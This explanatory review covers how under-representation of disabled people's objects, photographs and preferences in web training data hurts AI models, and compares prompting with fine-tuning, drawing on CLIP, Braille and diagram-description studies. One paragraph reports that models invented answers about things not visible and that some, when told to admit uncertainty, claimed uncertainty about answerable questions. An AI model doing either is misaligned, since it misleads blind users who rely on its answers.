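# Disability in AI training data, and whether prompting can replace fine-tuning on data from disabled people

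## The question and the terms it needs

Large AI models learn from text, images and audio that developers collect from the web. Many disabled people use these models for everyday tasks, such as identifying what is in a food packet, transcribing a conversation or putting an official letter into plainer words. But the web contains comparatively little of the data that models need for these users. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced walking sticks when asked for guide canes, the white canes that blind people use to find obstacles.

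Do models that learn from the web serve disabled people worse than other people? Where they do, can a better instruction at the time of use fix the problem, or does the model need further training? A user can write an instruction at almost no cost, while further training takes data, money and access to the model.

The cane example also suggests why the second question is hard. The prompt was already correct because it named the object. A longer prompt describing a thin white stick with a ball at its tip might or might not have produced a passable cane. Whether a description can make up for a missing concept depends on what the model has learned about the parts and whether the user knows enough to describe them.

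### Three kinds of under-representation

Under-representation means that a group's objects, inputs or preferences appear in the training data too rarely for a model to learn them as well as it learns those of other groups. These three shortages are separate problems, and fixing one may not help with another.

The guide cane is an example of missing content. Massiceti and colleagues found that objects such as Braille note-takers, talking-book players and liquid level indicators (which warn a blind person that a cup is nearly full) appear in web captions roughly sixteen times less often than ordinary objects. A model therefore has few chances to connect their names with their appearance. Whole topics can be missing in the same way, such as the rules of a benefit that only disabled people claim.

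A missing input is something common that reaches the model in an unusual form. A blind person photographing a box of cereal may blur it, tilt it or cut off half the label. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text) on 1,859 product photographs by blind and low-vision people. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of products in photographs without flaws, 75% where the photograph had a flaw, and 69% where it had several. Training data may not explain the whole drop, because a blurred photograph contains less information. But sighted people could recognise every product in the six flawed photographs printed as examples in the paper, and none of the four models named them all fully and accurately, so the photographs still contained information that the models failed to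 use. Atypical speech poses the same problem, because the words are ordinary but a stutter or slurring makes the recording unlike those the speech recogniser learned from.

Missing preferences are harder to notice, because the output can look good to a sighted developer. Someone who cannot see an image may want to know how many people are in it and where they stand, but web captions rarely include this. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that people caption a photograph "at the game today!" rather than counting the 37 people standing behind a field. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a dataset of two billion web images, express a spatial relation. In their tests, larger models and more data of the same sort did not fix the resulting weakness, because the additional captions had the same omissions. Asking annotators for the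 missing details did help. Kamath and colleagues measured skills such as counting and did not ask blind readers what they wanted. Applying their result to missing preferences is therefore an inference, but a fairly small one, since caption writers leave out what a sighted reader sees at a glance.

### Measuring a gap

A quality-of-service gap is the difference in how well one system works for two groups of users or their data. For accuracy, researchers usually state the gap in percentage points, by subtracting one percentage from the other. GPT-4.1's drop in accuracy from 98% to 75% is a gap of 23 percentage points. That is a relative drop of about 23.5% (23 divided by 98), but errors rose more than twelvefold, from 2 in 100 to 25 in 100. The increase in errors probably matters most to a user who depends on the answers.

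Ratings need a different measure, because whether a difference between two averages is large depends on how much individual ratings vary. Cohen's d, a common effect size, divides the difference between the means by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of both sets. Suppose one group of blind readers rates a set of image descriptions at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and an equally large group rates another set at 3.2. If the standard deviations are 1.1 and 1.3, the pooled value is √((1.1² + 1.3²)/2), or about 1.2, and d is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but these labels are only rules of thumb. A large d among sighted raters is not evidence about blind readers.

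### How a model learns from the web

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, together written as θ. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, a language model predicts the next word or word-piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts θ slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. CLIP, an older image-text model on which many later systems build, learns to match images with captions. It turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and training moves an image's list closer to its own caption's list and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP picks the label whose list is closest to the photograph's.

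Either way, the corrections come from examples, so a thing with few examples gets few corrections. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five pretraining datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 image models of that period. Each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of examples again. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of an object raises accuracy by ten points, the next ten points require another 9,000 pictures, which may not exist for an object like a guide cane.

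*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) attributes the failures of models such as GPT-4V and LLaVA mainly to training data. It also reports that the models contained the information needed to name an object but could not turn it into the right name without enough training examples. A model may therefore register the shape of a cane without connecting it to the word, which is a smaller problem than not registering the shape at all.

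### Prompting

Test-time prompting does not change the model's parameters θ. The model computes p_θ(y | x, c), the probability of an answer y given the user's input x, such as a photograph, and added context c. The context may be an instruction, a set of examples or a document. It may also come from the model itself, as in guided generation, where the model first writes questions and answers about an image and then uses them to write a description.

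*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to think about what c can do. It describes a pretrained model as roughly a predictor trained on many kinds of task, which uses the context to infer which one it faces. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with a random bias, and then steered them with a short prefix. A prefix could prepare a network for a coin with a bias of 0.2, but not properly for a mixture in which half the coins had a bias of 0.2 and half 0.8, because the flips in a prefix pull the network towards a single estimate of the bias. Changing the weights could prepare it for the mixture. In theory, then, a prompt works well when pretraining covered the target task, but a substantially new task may need new weights. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge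 that it is hard to say what counts as new for the largest models.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some sets of questions, no model with fixed weights can be made to produce every possible set of answers, to within a given error, using text prompts of practical length. This worst-case result shows that a good enough prompt can't always be found, but it leaves open whether one exists for a particular task such as describing a street crossing.

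Few-shot examples are a few worked cases placed in c, such as three photographs with good descriptions, followed by the photograph that needs one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that they work by activating relevant knowledge already stored in the weights. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) splits the gain from any context into the information it stores about the question, plus a correction to the model's starting assumptions, minus whatever the model fails to use. The correction explains why even examples with random labels can help, since they still show the format and the range of possible answers. So three examples from blind users may improve the output even if the model has not learned what blind users prefer.

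Retrieval fills c automatically. A search program finds the passages in a document store that are closest to the request and pastes them into the prompt. The store could hold guidelines for image descriptions or a user's own past corrections. The result then depends on whether the search finds the right passage. Chlon and Huang show how large this effect can be in a network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes from scattered points. One patch of points covering the relevant feature cut the prediction loss there from 4.99 bits to 0.046, while eight patches that missed the feature raised it to 9.06.

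### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller and more specific dataset, so that θ becomes θ′ and the model computes p_θ′(y | x), with or without a prompt. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search among the behaviours a fixed model can reach, and fine-tuning as a way to change which behaviours it can reach. The two are easy to combine because people still prompt a fine-tuned model.

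LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the number of parameters that fine-tuning must train. It freezes each large weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA and training adjusts only B and A. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they have 65,536 entries, or about 0.4% as many. These two matrices can be stored separately for each user group or even each user.

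DPO, or direct preference optimization, fine-tunes on choices instead of model answers. Each training item has an input x, an answer y⁺ that a rater preferred and an answer y⁻ that the rater rejected. Training minimises

L(θ) = −E log σ( β · [ log( p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here p_ref is the model before this training, E is an average over the pairs, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from p_ref. Training makes the preferred answer more probable than it used to be, relative to the rejected one. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the preferred answer becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626. The formula doesn't take into account who the rater was, so pairs from sighted raters will teach the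 model sighted raters' preferences.

### Changing the weights and choosing the data

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and prompting does not, but both can use either target-group data or proxy data. Target-group data are data that the people a system should serve have produced, chosen or rated. Proxy data come from others on their behalf, such as sighted annotators or another model.

| | Target-group data | Proxy data |
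|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | Five photographs by blind users, supplied as examples of an object | Descriptions of the object by GPT-4 |
| Weights changed | Recordings by people with atypical speech, used to fine-tune a speech recogniser | Computer-generated images of Braille, used to fine-tune a vision-language model |

Massiceti and colleagues tested both entries in the top row on CLIP. On tidy photographs of disability-related objects, accuracy rose from 41.8% to at best 50.1% with GPT-4's descriptions and to 86.2% with the five photographs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data's origin, since a photograph also carries more visual detail than a sentence. Still, the larger gain came from the photographs people supplied, without any change to CLIP's weights.

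*Learning to Read Braille* (Jangra, Gawane and colleagues, 2026) is an example of training on proxy data. Jangra and colleagues collected 259 photographs of real Braille. With a plain instruction and no examples, GPT-6.1 Sol transcribed 54% of the letter-by-letter texts exactly, and no other general model working without tools passed 12%. A small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, reached 87% after they fine-tuned it on about 277,000 synthetic images. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 88% without fine-tuning, using tools to crop and enlarge images, but took about three minutes and cost about half a dollar per image. On contracted Braille, where one sign can stand for a whole word, the fine-tuned model led by 61% to 41%, though on only 44 photographs.

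The choice of proxy mattered. Jangra and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 11B with LoRA on an older synthetic set, and it read one of the 259 photographs correctly. Trained the same way on the new set, whose dot sizes and spacing followed measurements of real Braille, it read 72 to 76%. Qwen3.5-2B, trained on the older set, scored 96% on held-out synthetic images but 3% on real photographs of letter-by-letter Braille, so a developer who tested it only on synthetic images would have thought it worked.

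### Learning from a prompt and learning by training

General research compares prompting and fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to disability. Early comparisons were uneven because they often tested a very large model with examples in its prompt against a much smaller fine-tuned one. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods using the same models and the same number of examples. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another and identifying paraphrases. The two methods performed similarly, including on test sets unlike the training data, and the results of both varied considerably from run to run.

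Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for prompting in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and asked questions that required an inference. In one test, the model learned facts that put a name before a description, then had to supply the name when given the description. It scored near zero after plain fine-tuning and near the maximum with the facts in its prompt. Fine-tuning caught up once the researchers had a model write out inferences from the facts and added them to the training data. These results favour prompting for a short set of description guidelines, which a model must apply to cases the guidelines never mention, though the evidence comes from one model and mostly nonsense words.

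Newer work suggests that the answer depends on how closely future cases resemble the examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught artificial grammars to 18 open models, using up to 1,024 example strings, and checked whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than faulty ones. Fine-tuning generally did better than learning from the prompt when the test strings came from the same grammar as the examples, but the two methods performed equally well on different grammars. Learning from the prompt also varied much more between models and changed with the symbols used to write the language.

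Comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning also depend on how well each is done, because a weak prompt makes fine-tuning look necessary and a careless training run makes prompting look better than it is. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B raised its F1 score (a measure of correct classification that runs from 0 to 1) from 0.222 to 0.353, but the comparison was with a prompt with no examples. *GEPA* (2025) searched systematically for good prompts, which beat reinforcement-learning fine-tuning by an average of 6% across six tasks.

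The amount of data can also affect whether prompting or training works better. When Chlon and Huang predicted air pressure on wing sections, the trained model beat the model that learned from context in every run with 128 example designs, but lost two runs out of three with 32. Wing sections are very different from image descriptions, but this result gives a project with a few dozen examples from disabled users a reason to try prompting before training a model.

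## Recognising objects that blind people use

An app that names objects for blind people may fail because the photographs are dark or blurred, or because the objects rarely appear on the web. Massiceti and colleagues tried to separate these easily confused problems by testing 25 versions of CLIP of different sizes, trained on between 1.4 million and 3.8 billion image-caption pairs. CLIP dates from 2021 but is still useful to study because anyone can search the captions used to train many of its versions, whereas most companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret.

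### The fifteen-point gap

Two of the datasets in the study came from blind and low-vision people. ORBIT holds 3,822 videos of 486 objects, which 67 people filmed with their phones. Each video shows an object either by itself ("clean") or among other things ("clutter"). VizWiz-Classification holds 8,900 photographs that people took with an app for asking questions about what was in front of them. The researchers compared these with MS-COCO and Open Images, two standard research datasets of photographs from Flickr.

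CLIP compares a photograph's list of numbers, u, with a label's list, v, using cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Suppose a photograph of a white cane scores 0.24 for "guide cane", 0.27 for "umbrella" and 0.15 for "remote control". CLIP picks the highest-scoring label, "umbrella", and has no option to leave the photograph unlabelled. Choosing among 80 labels is easier than choosing among 20,000, so the researchers used the same number of candidate labels for every dataset.

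On average, accuracy was 15.0 percentage points lower on the blind users' images than on the web images. Across the 25 versions, the gap ranged from 6.7 points for the largest model, which was trained on LAION-2B, to 22.8 points for a small model trained on only 14 million pairs. Missing assistive devices can't be the whole explanation, because none of the 200 labels in VizWiz-Classification is an assistive device.

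### Objects, photographs and words

To isolate the effect of the object, Massiceti and colleagues used ORBIT alone. Three annotators sorted its objects into 431 ordinary ones, such as keys and mugs, and 55 "disability objects". Most of these were things that only blind and low-vision people use, such as white canes and Braille displays, but the group also included dog leads, spectacles and inhalers. CLIP had to pick the right label from 20, 19 of which belonged to ordinary objects, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

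In the clean videos, CLIP recognised 58.9% of ordinary objects and 41.8% of disability objects, a gap of 17.1 points. In the cluttered videos, the figures were 50.9% and 25.8%, a gap of 25.1 points. Accuracy was lower for the objects that only blind and low-vision people use, at 36.5% in the clean videos and 22.6% in the cluttered ones. Blind and low-vision people filmed all of these videos, so a difference between blind and sighted photographers cannot explain the gaps.

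Image quality also mattered. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each image flaw changed the chance of a correct answer, with the other flaws held fixed.

| Flaw | Average loss in ORBIT (points) | Average loss in VizWiz-Classification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor lighting | 23 | 8 |
| Blur | 11 | 1 |
| Unusual camera angle | 9 | 8 |
| Something covering the object | 9 | 14 |

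The two columns differ a good deal, partly because of how people made the recordings. In ORBIT, accuracy was higher when the object was badly framed. The instructions were to start each video close to the object and then move back, so the early frames cut off its edges but showed it large.

With all these flaws held fixed, accuracy was still 29 points lower on objects that only blind and low-vision people use. Most flaws lowered accuracy about as much on these objects as on ordinary ones, but in the eight largest versions of CLIP, poor lighting lowered it by 13 to 37 points more on the specialised objects. This estimate rests on only about 200 badly lit frames, so its size is doubtful, but poor lighting is also the flaw that someone who can't see is least likely to notice.

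The wording of the label also affects accuracy. Blind people often describe things by how they feel, so the researchers labelled 208 ORBIT objects with both a colour and a material and compared prompts like "yellow mug" and "plastic cup". CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate when the prompt gave the colour. In the clean videos, adding the colour to an object's name raised the average match between text and image from 24.07 to 25.20 on the study's scale, while adding the correct material lowered it to 23.88. A user who adds a true and relevant detail to the prompt could therefore get a worse answer. Web captions mention colours about four times as often as materials, which probably contributes to the gap, though colour is also easier to see in a photograph than material.

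### Counting captions

Massiceti and colleagues next checked how often three large sets of web captions mention the ORBIT objects. They listed 222 terms for disability objects and 312 for ordinary objects, then searched the captions' noun phrases for these terms.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 401 million | 2.32 billion | 1.39 billion |
| Mentions of disability objects | 18,326 | 70,939 | 48,672 |
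| Mentions of ordinary objects | 425,046 | 1,550,043 | 1,126,356 |
| Published ratio per term | 16.8 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The last row adjusts for the different numbers of terms. In LAION-2B, 70,939 mentions across 222 terms average about 320 per term, and 1,550,043 across 312 average about 4,968. The ratio is roughly 15.5, which the paper prints as 15.6.

The sixteenfold figure almost certainly makes assistive devices such as white canes look more common than they are. Of the 70,939 mentions, 68,169 are for spectacles, and the search terms for spectacles included "glass", "frame" and "optical", so a picture frame or a glass vase would have counted. The other twelve kinds of object share 2,770 mentions. Guide canes have 79, Braille readers 8, liquid level sensors 5 and digital book players 2, against 21,201 for purses and wallets. Without spectacles, the average is about 13 mentions per term,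 some 370 times fewer than for ordinary objects. That ratio is too rough to rely on, because the list gave each device many names, and those that hardly anyone uses ("speech-based label printer") pull the average down.

The search probably counted each distinct phrase once, however many captions it appeared in. LAION-2B's captions contain the bare phrase "man" 21 million times, yet the search total is only about 324,000 for "black" and about 100,000 for "t-shirt" and "tee" together, which is hard to believe if every occurrence was counted. If so, the 79 for guide canes means 79 different phrases, and the ratio reflects variety of wording as much as frequency.

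Even a perfect count of captions would not show what is in the pictures. A photograph of a man with a white cane may be captioned "crossing the high street", and a "white cane" in a caption may be a sweet. Udandarao and colleagues searched both images and captions for their list of concepts, and found that the two had no concept in common in 5% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a smaller dataset. A count also cannot establish that rarity causes errors, which would require evidence on many concepts at once.

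### From rarity to error

In Massiceti and colleagues' tests, versions of CLIP with more training data were generally more accurate on both kinds of object, but the gap between the two stayed roughly constant. This looks odd at first, since more data should mean more canes. The relation that Udandarao and colleagues found across thousands of concepts suggests why it happens. Written as a formula, it is

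accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f)

where f is the number of training examples that contain the concept, b is the gain in accuracy from multiplying the examples by ten, and a is a constant. For a common object with f_c examples and a rare one with f_r, the difference in accuracy is b · log₁₀(f_c / f_r). If a developer collects ten times as much of the same web, f_c and f_r both grow tenfold. Both accuracies rise by b, the ratio stays the same and so does the gap.

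Switching to another web dataset would probably not help much either. Udandarao and colleagues compared four datasets that differ greatly in size and filtering, and found that concept frequencies correlated between them at 0.63 to 0.97. LAION-2B has seven times as many noun phrases as LAION-400M but fewer than four times as many different ones. Collecting pictures of the rare objects in particular would raise their share of the data. Massiceti and colleagues suggest crawling the websites of companies that make assistive devices.

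For a sixteenfold shortage, the formula predicts a gap of about 1.2 times b, because the base-10 logarithm of 16 is about 1.2. If each tenfold increase is worth ten points (b = 10), the predicted gap is 12 points, which is less than the 17.1 that CLIP showed on clean videos. Matching the observed gap would require a b of around 14, or about 6.7 if the shortage were 370-fold. The slope b varies between models and tasks, so this arithmetic shows only that rarity could account for a gap of the observed size.

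Udandarao and colleagues still found the relation after removing the 50 million training images that most resembled the test images, and they also found it in models trained only on synthetic pictures and captions. They then collected 130,000 web photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Rarity therefore seems able to lower accuracy even when the objects are unrelated to disability and the photographs are not badly taken.

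In that test, however, more capable models narrowed the gap on rare concepts, gaining about 1.6 points on them for every point they gained on ImageNet. In the ORBIT tests, larger CLIP models did not narrow the gap between disability objects and ordinary ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the best models had little room left to improve on ImageNet, while accuracy on ordinary objects in ORBIT was 59% and could still rise a lot.

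The formula also describes averages over many concepts, so it predicts results for single objects poorly. White canes, with 79 mentions in LAION-2B, were among the five disability objects that CLIP recognised best. So was a Braille display, although the whole group of Braille readers has only 8 mentions. A dictaphone was among the five recognised worst, despite 185 mentions of dictaphones. The objects' appearance may explain these results. A white cane may be easy to tell from 19 household objects because it is long and white, even if the model has learned little about canes. A dictaphone may be hard to tell from a remote control because it is a small grey box with buttons.

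### Descriptions against example photographs

If the model doesn't link an object's name to its appearance, someone can describe or show the object when using the model. Massiceti and colleagues tried replacing the bare label with GPT-4's descriptions, using two published methods, and also tried giving the model five example images of each object.

| Accuracy (%) | Disability, clean | Ordinary, clean | Gap | Disability, clutter | Ordinary, clutter | Gap |
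|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | 41.8 | 58.9 | 17.1 | 25.8 | 50.9 | 25.1 |
| Descriptions, method 1 | 48.3 | 57.0 | 8.7 | 32.1 | 50.2 | 18.1 |
| Descriptions, method 2 | 50.1 | 57.0 | 6.9 | 34.2 | 49.4 | 15.2 |
| Five example images | 86.2 | 88.3 | 2.1 | 54.5 | 69.1 | 14.6 |

Adding descriptions helped and took almost no effort. They would help with an object like the Victor Reader Stream, an audiobook player, because its appearance can't be guessed from its name. But the fall in the clean gap from 17.1 to 6.9 slightly overstates the benefit, since only 8.3 of those 10.2 points came from better recognition of disability objects. The other 1.9 came from worse recognition of everything else.

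The five-image method works differently. It averages the lists of numbers for an object's five examples into one "prototype":

c_k = (1/5) · Σ u_i

Each new photograph then gets the label of the nearest prototype. The method uses blind people's own images without changing CLIP's weights. It doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so it no longer matters that web captions rarely contain the words "liquid level indicator". The jump to 86.2% suggests that CLIP could already distinguish most of these objects visually but connected them poorly to their names.

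How well five photographs work also depends on large-scale pretraining, which they supplement but do not replace. On clean videos, the remaining gap was nine or ten times as large for models pretrained on fewer than 100 million pairs as for models pretrained on more than a billion.

There are two reasons to discount the 86.2% somewhat. First, CLIP needed five images of each of the twenty candidate objects, so someone, often the blind user, has to take a hundred photographs. Second, each ORBIT object belonged to a particular person, so the examples probably showed the same object as the test image, such as the same cane. Recognising a user's own cane is useful for a phone to do, but it is easier than recognising a cane the model has never seen.

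The results in clutter are less encouraging. The better description method correctly identifies disability objects, such as a Braille note-taker on a crowded desk, 34.2% of the time, compared with 54.5% when using five images. Neither is good enough for a blind person to rely on. Disability objects trail other objects by almost the same amount under both methods, 15.2 and 14.6 points, so reporting only the gap would make the methods look equivalent. Even with 40 images per object, disability objects remained 14 to 15 points behind.

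Clutter may cause trouble partly because the combination of objects is unfamiliar. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) measures how familiar a pair is using pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how often two words appear together in captions divided by how often they would do so by chance. If "broom" and "kettle" each appear in one caption in a thousand, they would appear together by chance in one in a million. If they actually appear together in one in ten million, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is negative. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures of paired objects and found that CLIP was 14 points less accurate on the least familiar 5% of pairs than on the most familiar 5%. Because the score corrects for how common each word is, even an ordinary mug can be harder to recognise when it is next to something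 it rarely appears with, such as a Braille display.

Massiceti and colleagues did not fine-tune CLIP, so their study doesn't show whether fine-tuning would work better than examples when images are cluttered. Qu and Xie provide some indirect evidence. They pasted small pictures of other objects into ordinary photographs, which produced a 10-point difference between unfamiliar and familiar pairs. Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs cut the difference to 1 point on new photographs edited in the same way, but had hardly any effect on the generated pictures. A developer who wanted to use training to improve recognition in cluttered images would probably need images of real clutter from the people who will use the system.

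### Systems built on CLIP

CLIP's weaknesses can carry over to systems that use it as a component. Massiceti and colleagues tested three such systems on the five best-recognised and five worst-recognised objects in each of two groups, disability objects and ordinary objects. OWL-ViT, which draws a box around a named object, found six of the ten ordinary objects in every one of nine images, but only three of the ten disability objects. Its confidence in its correct boxes was about five times lower for disability objects, so an app that hid low-confidence answers would hide correct ones. CLIPSeg, which marks an object's pixels, was about twice as likely to mark the wrong thing in cluttered scenes when looking for a disability object.

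The image generator DALL-E 2 did worst. The researchers gave it two prompts per object, one with just the name and one that placed the object on a surface next to other things, and judged four pictures for each prompt. It drew the right object in 74 of 80 pictures for ordinary objects and 18 of 80 for disability objects. The walking sticks it drew for guide canes were at least related to the request. But it drew random patterns of dots for a Braille display, colourful thermometers for a liquid level sensor, and books or rivers for a Victor Reader Stream.

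None of DALL-E 2's pictures showed a valid guide cane, although white canes were among the objects CLIP recognised best. Picking a cane out of twenty options requires much less information about canes than drawing one, so high accuracy on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that a model has learned what an object is. DALL-E 2 came out in 2022, and its failures don't show how current image generators would perform.

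### Newer models

Current assistants answer in free text, and their language component is far stronger than CLIP's. There is some reason to expect this to help with rare objects. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) compared systems on LVIS, a test with 1,203 categories, many of them rare. Models built around a large language model generally beat detectors that use an older text component such as CLIP's, and the paper attributes this to the larger models' better language understanding.

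The advantage has not been enough for assistive devices, at least in open models. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on 1,036 ORBIT clips and used another language model to grade the answers. Scores ranged from 52.2% to 69.8% on general objects and from 20.8% to 44.2% on assistive ones. Every model scored at least 20 points lower on assistive objects. Qwen2-VL, the best on general objects, scored 39.7% on assistive ones. A typical error was calling a liquid level indicator a measuring cup. These scores aren't comparable with CLIP's, because the models had to produce a name instead of choosing from twenty, but the same kind of gap appeared in models with a very different design.

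All seven were open models of moderate size from around 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 may well do better. *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a November 2026 survey of navigation aids, still lists white canes, tactile paving and Braille among the weak points of general models, but it bases this on earlier work rather than a new test. Frequency still seems to matter in somewhat newer systems. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognised an emotion more accurately when its name was more common in books. However, recognising emotions is very different from recognising canes, and frequency in books only approximates frequency in the training data.

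Poor photographs remain a problem even when the object is familiar. In the product tests by Garg and colleagues, which used photographs from VizWiz, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95.7% on flawless images to 71.7% on flawed ones. The open models fell much further, Llama 3.2 90B from 86.1% to 44.1% and Molmo 72B from 86.8% to 36.1%. The better open model trailed GPT-4.1 by 12 points on flawless images and 31 points on flawed ones. This is a problem for blind people who want to keep private photographs off a company's servers, because open models are the ones they could run themselves. The errors can also be dangerous. One respondent to the accompanying survey, whose husband was severely allergic to peaches, had used a tool that mistook canned pears for canned peaches.

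An assistant that admitted uncertainty would do less harm in such cases. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested whether models would do this by asking about things the ORBIT videos did not show, such as what was written on a parcel when no text was visible. The models mostly made up an answer, and the best scored 17.7%. When the prompt told them to express uncertainty where needed, some improved a little, but others began to claim uncertainty about questions they could have answered.

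## Describing school diagrams for blind learners

A diagram of the water cycle in a school science book has labels, arrows and an order in which to read them. A model may recognise every cloud and river and still describe the diagram badly, for example by listing the colours and leaving out what the arrows mean. A useful description depends on what a blind pupil or teacher wants from the text, so the training data probably has too little information about those preferences.

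Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Sightation Counts*, tried prompting, fine-tuning and a combination of the two on this task, and asked blind teachers to rate the results. They inferred that prompting may have helped because pretraining data under-represent blind people's needs, and that fine-tuning on their dataset achieves something that prompting cannot, but the evidence for both inferences is weaker than it first looks.

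### How guided generation works

Kang and colleagues used about 5,000 diagrams from AI2D, a collection of school science diagrams. In their plain prompt, they gave the model a diagram and asked for one informative paragraph of under 200 words. The paragraph could also explain points that someone trying to understand the diagram would be curious about.

Guided generation adds a step before this. The model first writes six questions and answers about the diagram, covering its main structure and finer details. For a food web, one question might be which animals eat the grasshopper. The model then receives the diagram again with the questions and answers, and writes the paragraph under almost the same instructions as before. Kang and colleagues expected the questions to help the model work out which parts of the diagram matter.

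The question-writing prompt states that blind and low-vision people will rely on the text instead of viewing the image, while the plain prompt doesn't mention blind people. A comparison of the two methods therefore tests three changes at once: the extra pass, the question-and-answer format and the information about the reader.

It is also unclear which model wrote the questions given to the smaller models. The published dataset has 29,438 question-answer pairs for 4,903 diagrams, about six per diagram, so every model may have received the same set. If a larger model wrote that set, a small model's prompt for guided generation included the larger model's interpretation of the diagram.

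### What the sighted annotators chose

GPT-4o mini and the open model Qwen2-VL 72B each described every diagram twice, once with the plain prompt and once with guided generation, producing about 20,000 descriptions. Kang and colleagues then recruited 30 sighted people to assess descriptions instead of writing them. Assessing takes less effort, and earlier research had found that descriptions by sighted crowdworkers were less useful to blind readers than to sighted ones.

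The annotators evaluated descriptions of 998 diagrams, with three people assigned to nearly every diagram. They picked the better description from each model's pair and rated all four descriptions from 1 to 5 for factuality, informativeness, succinctness and diversity (whether the text conveys the diagram in several ways). They also copied the sentence that contributed most to each description. On average, they rated GPT-4o mini's guided descriptions more succinct than its plain ones (4.04 against 3.56) but less informative (4.03 against 4.37).

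Kang and colleagues told the annotators that the project aimed to help blind people, but that this stage would measure how well current models served sighted users. They asked each annotator which description they personally thought was better. The choices therefore reflect sighted people's own preferences rather than their guesses about what blind readers would prefer.

Kang and colleagues used these judgments to build about 16,000 pairs for DPO, each with a preferred and a rejected description. About 2,000 come directly from the annotators' choices between a model's plain and guided descriptions. Another 4,000 match a GPT-4o mini description with a Qwen2-VL one, and the description with the higher average rating counts as preferred.

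The remaining 10,000 pairs are artificial. If an annotator picked the third sentence of a seven-sentence description as the best, the rejected version leaves out that sentence, and the preferred version leaves out one of the other six at random. The two versions are about equally long, so training pushes the model towards the kind of sentence the annotator liked. Five in eight of the training pairs are therefore based on an annotator's choice of a single sentence, and no pair contains a blind person's choice.

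### Training the 2B and 7B models

Kang and colleagues trained two smaller versions of Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 4,000 descriptions of 1,000 diagrams outside the annotated set, then applied DPO using the 16,000 pairs.

The 4,000 descriptions came from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL 72B, so the small models were copying larger ones and could have improved even if the sighted people's ratings contributed nothing. Training changed all the weights of the 2B model but used LoRA for the 7B model. If the two models respond differently, the reason may be the training method as well as the size.

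### The teachers' ratings

Seventeen teachers from schools for the blind judged the results. Eight were blind or had low vision (BLV) and nine were sighted, although an appendix lists ten sighted teachers. All eight BLV teachers were in the most severe category of visual impairment, and six of them had taught for at least 19 years.

Each BLV teacher received 40 diagrams, each with two descriptions. They rated each description from 1 to 5 for succinctness, for diversity and for three kinds of usefulness: as a summary, for answering multiple-choice questions and for answering open-ended questions. They also rated how interpretive each description was. Kang and colleagues left this rating out of their average effects because an interpretive description isn't necessarily better or worse than a factual one.

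The blind and low-vision teachers judged the text without being able to check it against the diagram, and they didn't have to use it to answer any questions. A fluent description that reversed one of the arrows might have scored well with them. Only the sighted teachers rated factuality.

Each comparison probably depended on the ratings of one BLV teacher. Each teacher rated 40 pairs, and nearly all the published means are consistent with an average of 40 whole-number ratings, which is always a multiple of 0.025 before rounding.

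### The effects of prompting and training

The table gives the effect sizes (Cohen's d) that Kang and colleagues report from the BLV teachers' ratings. A positive number means the change led to higher ratings.

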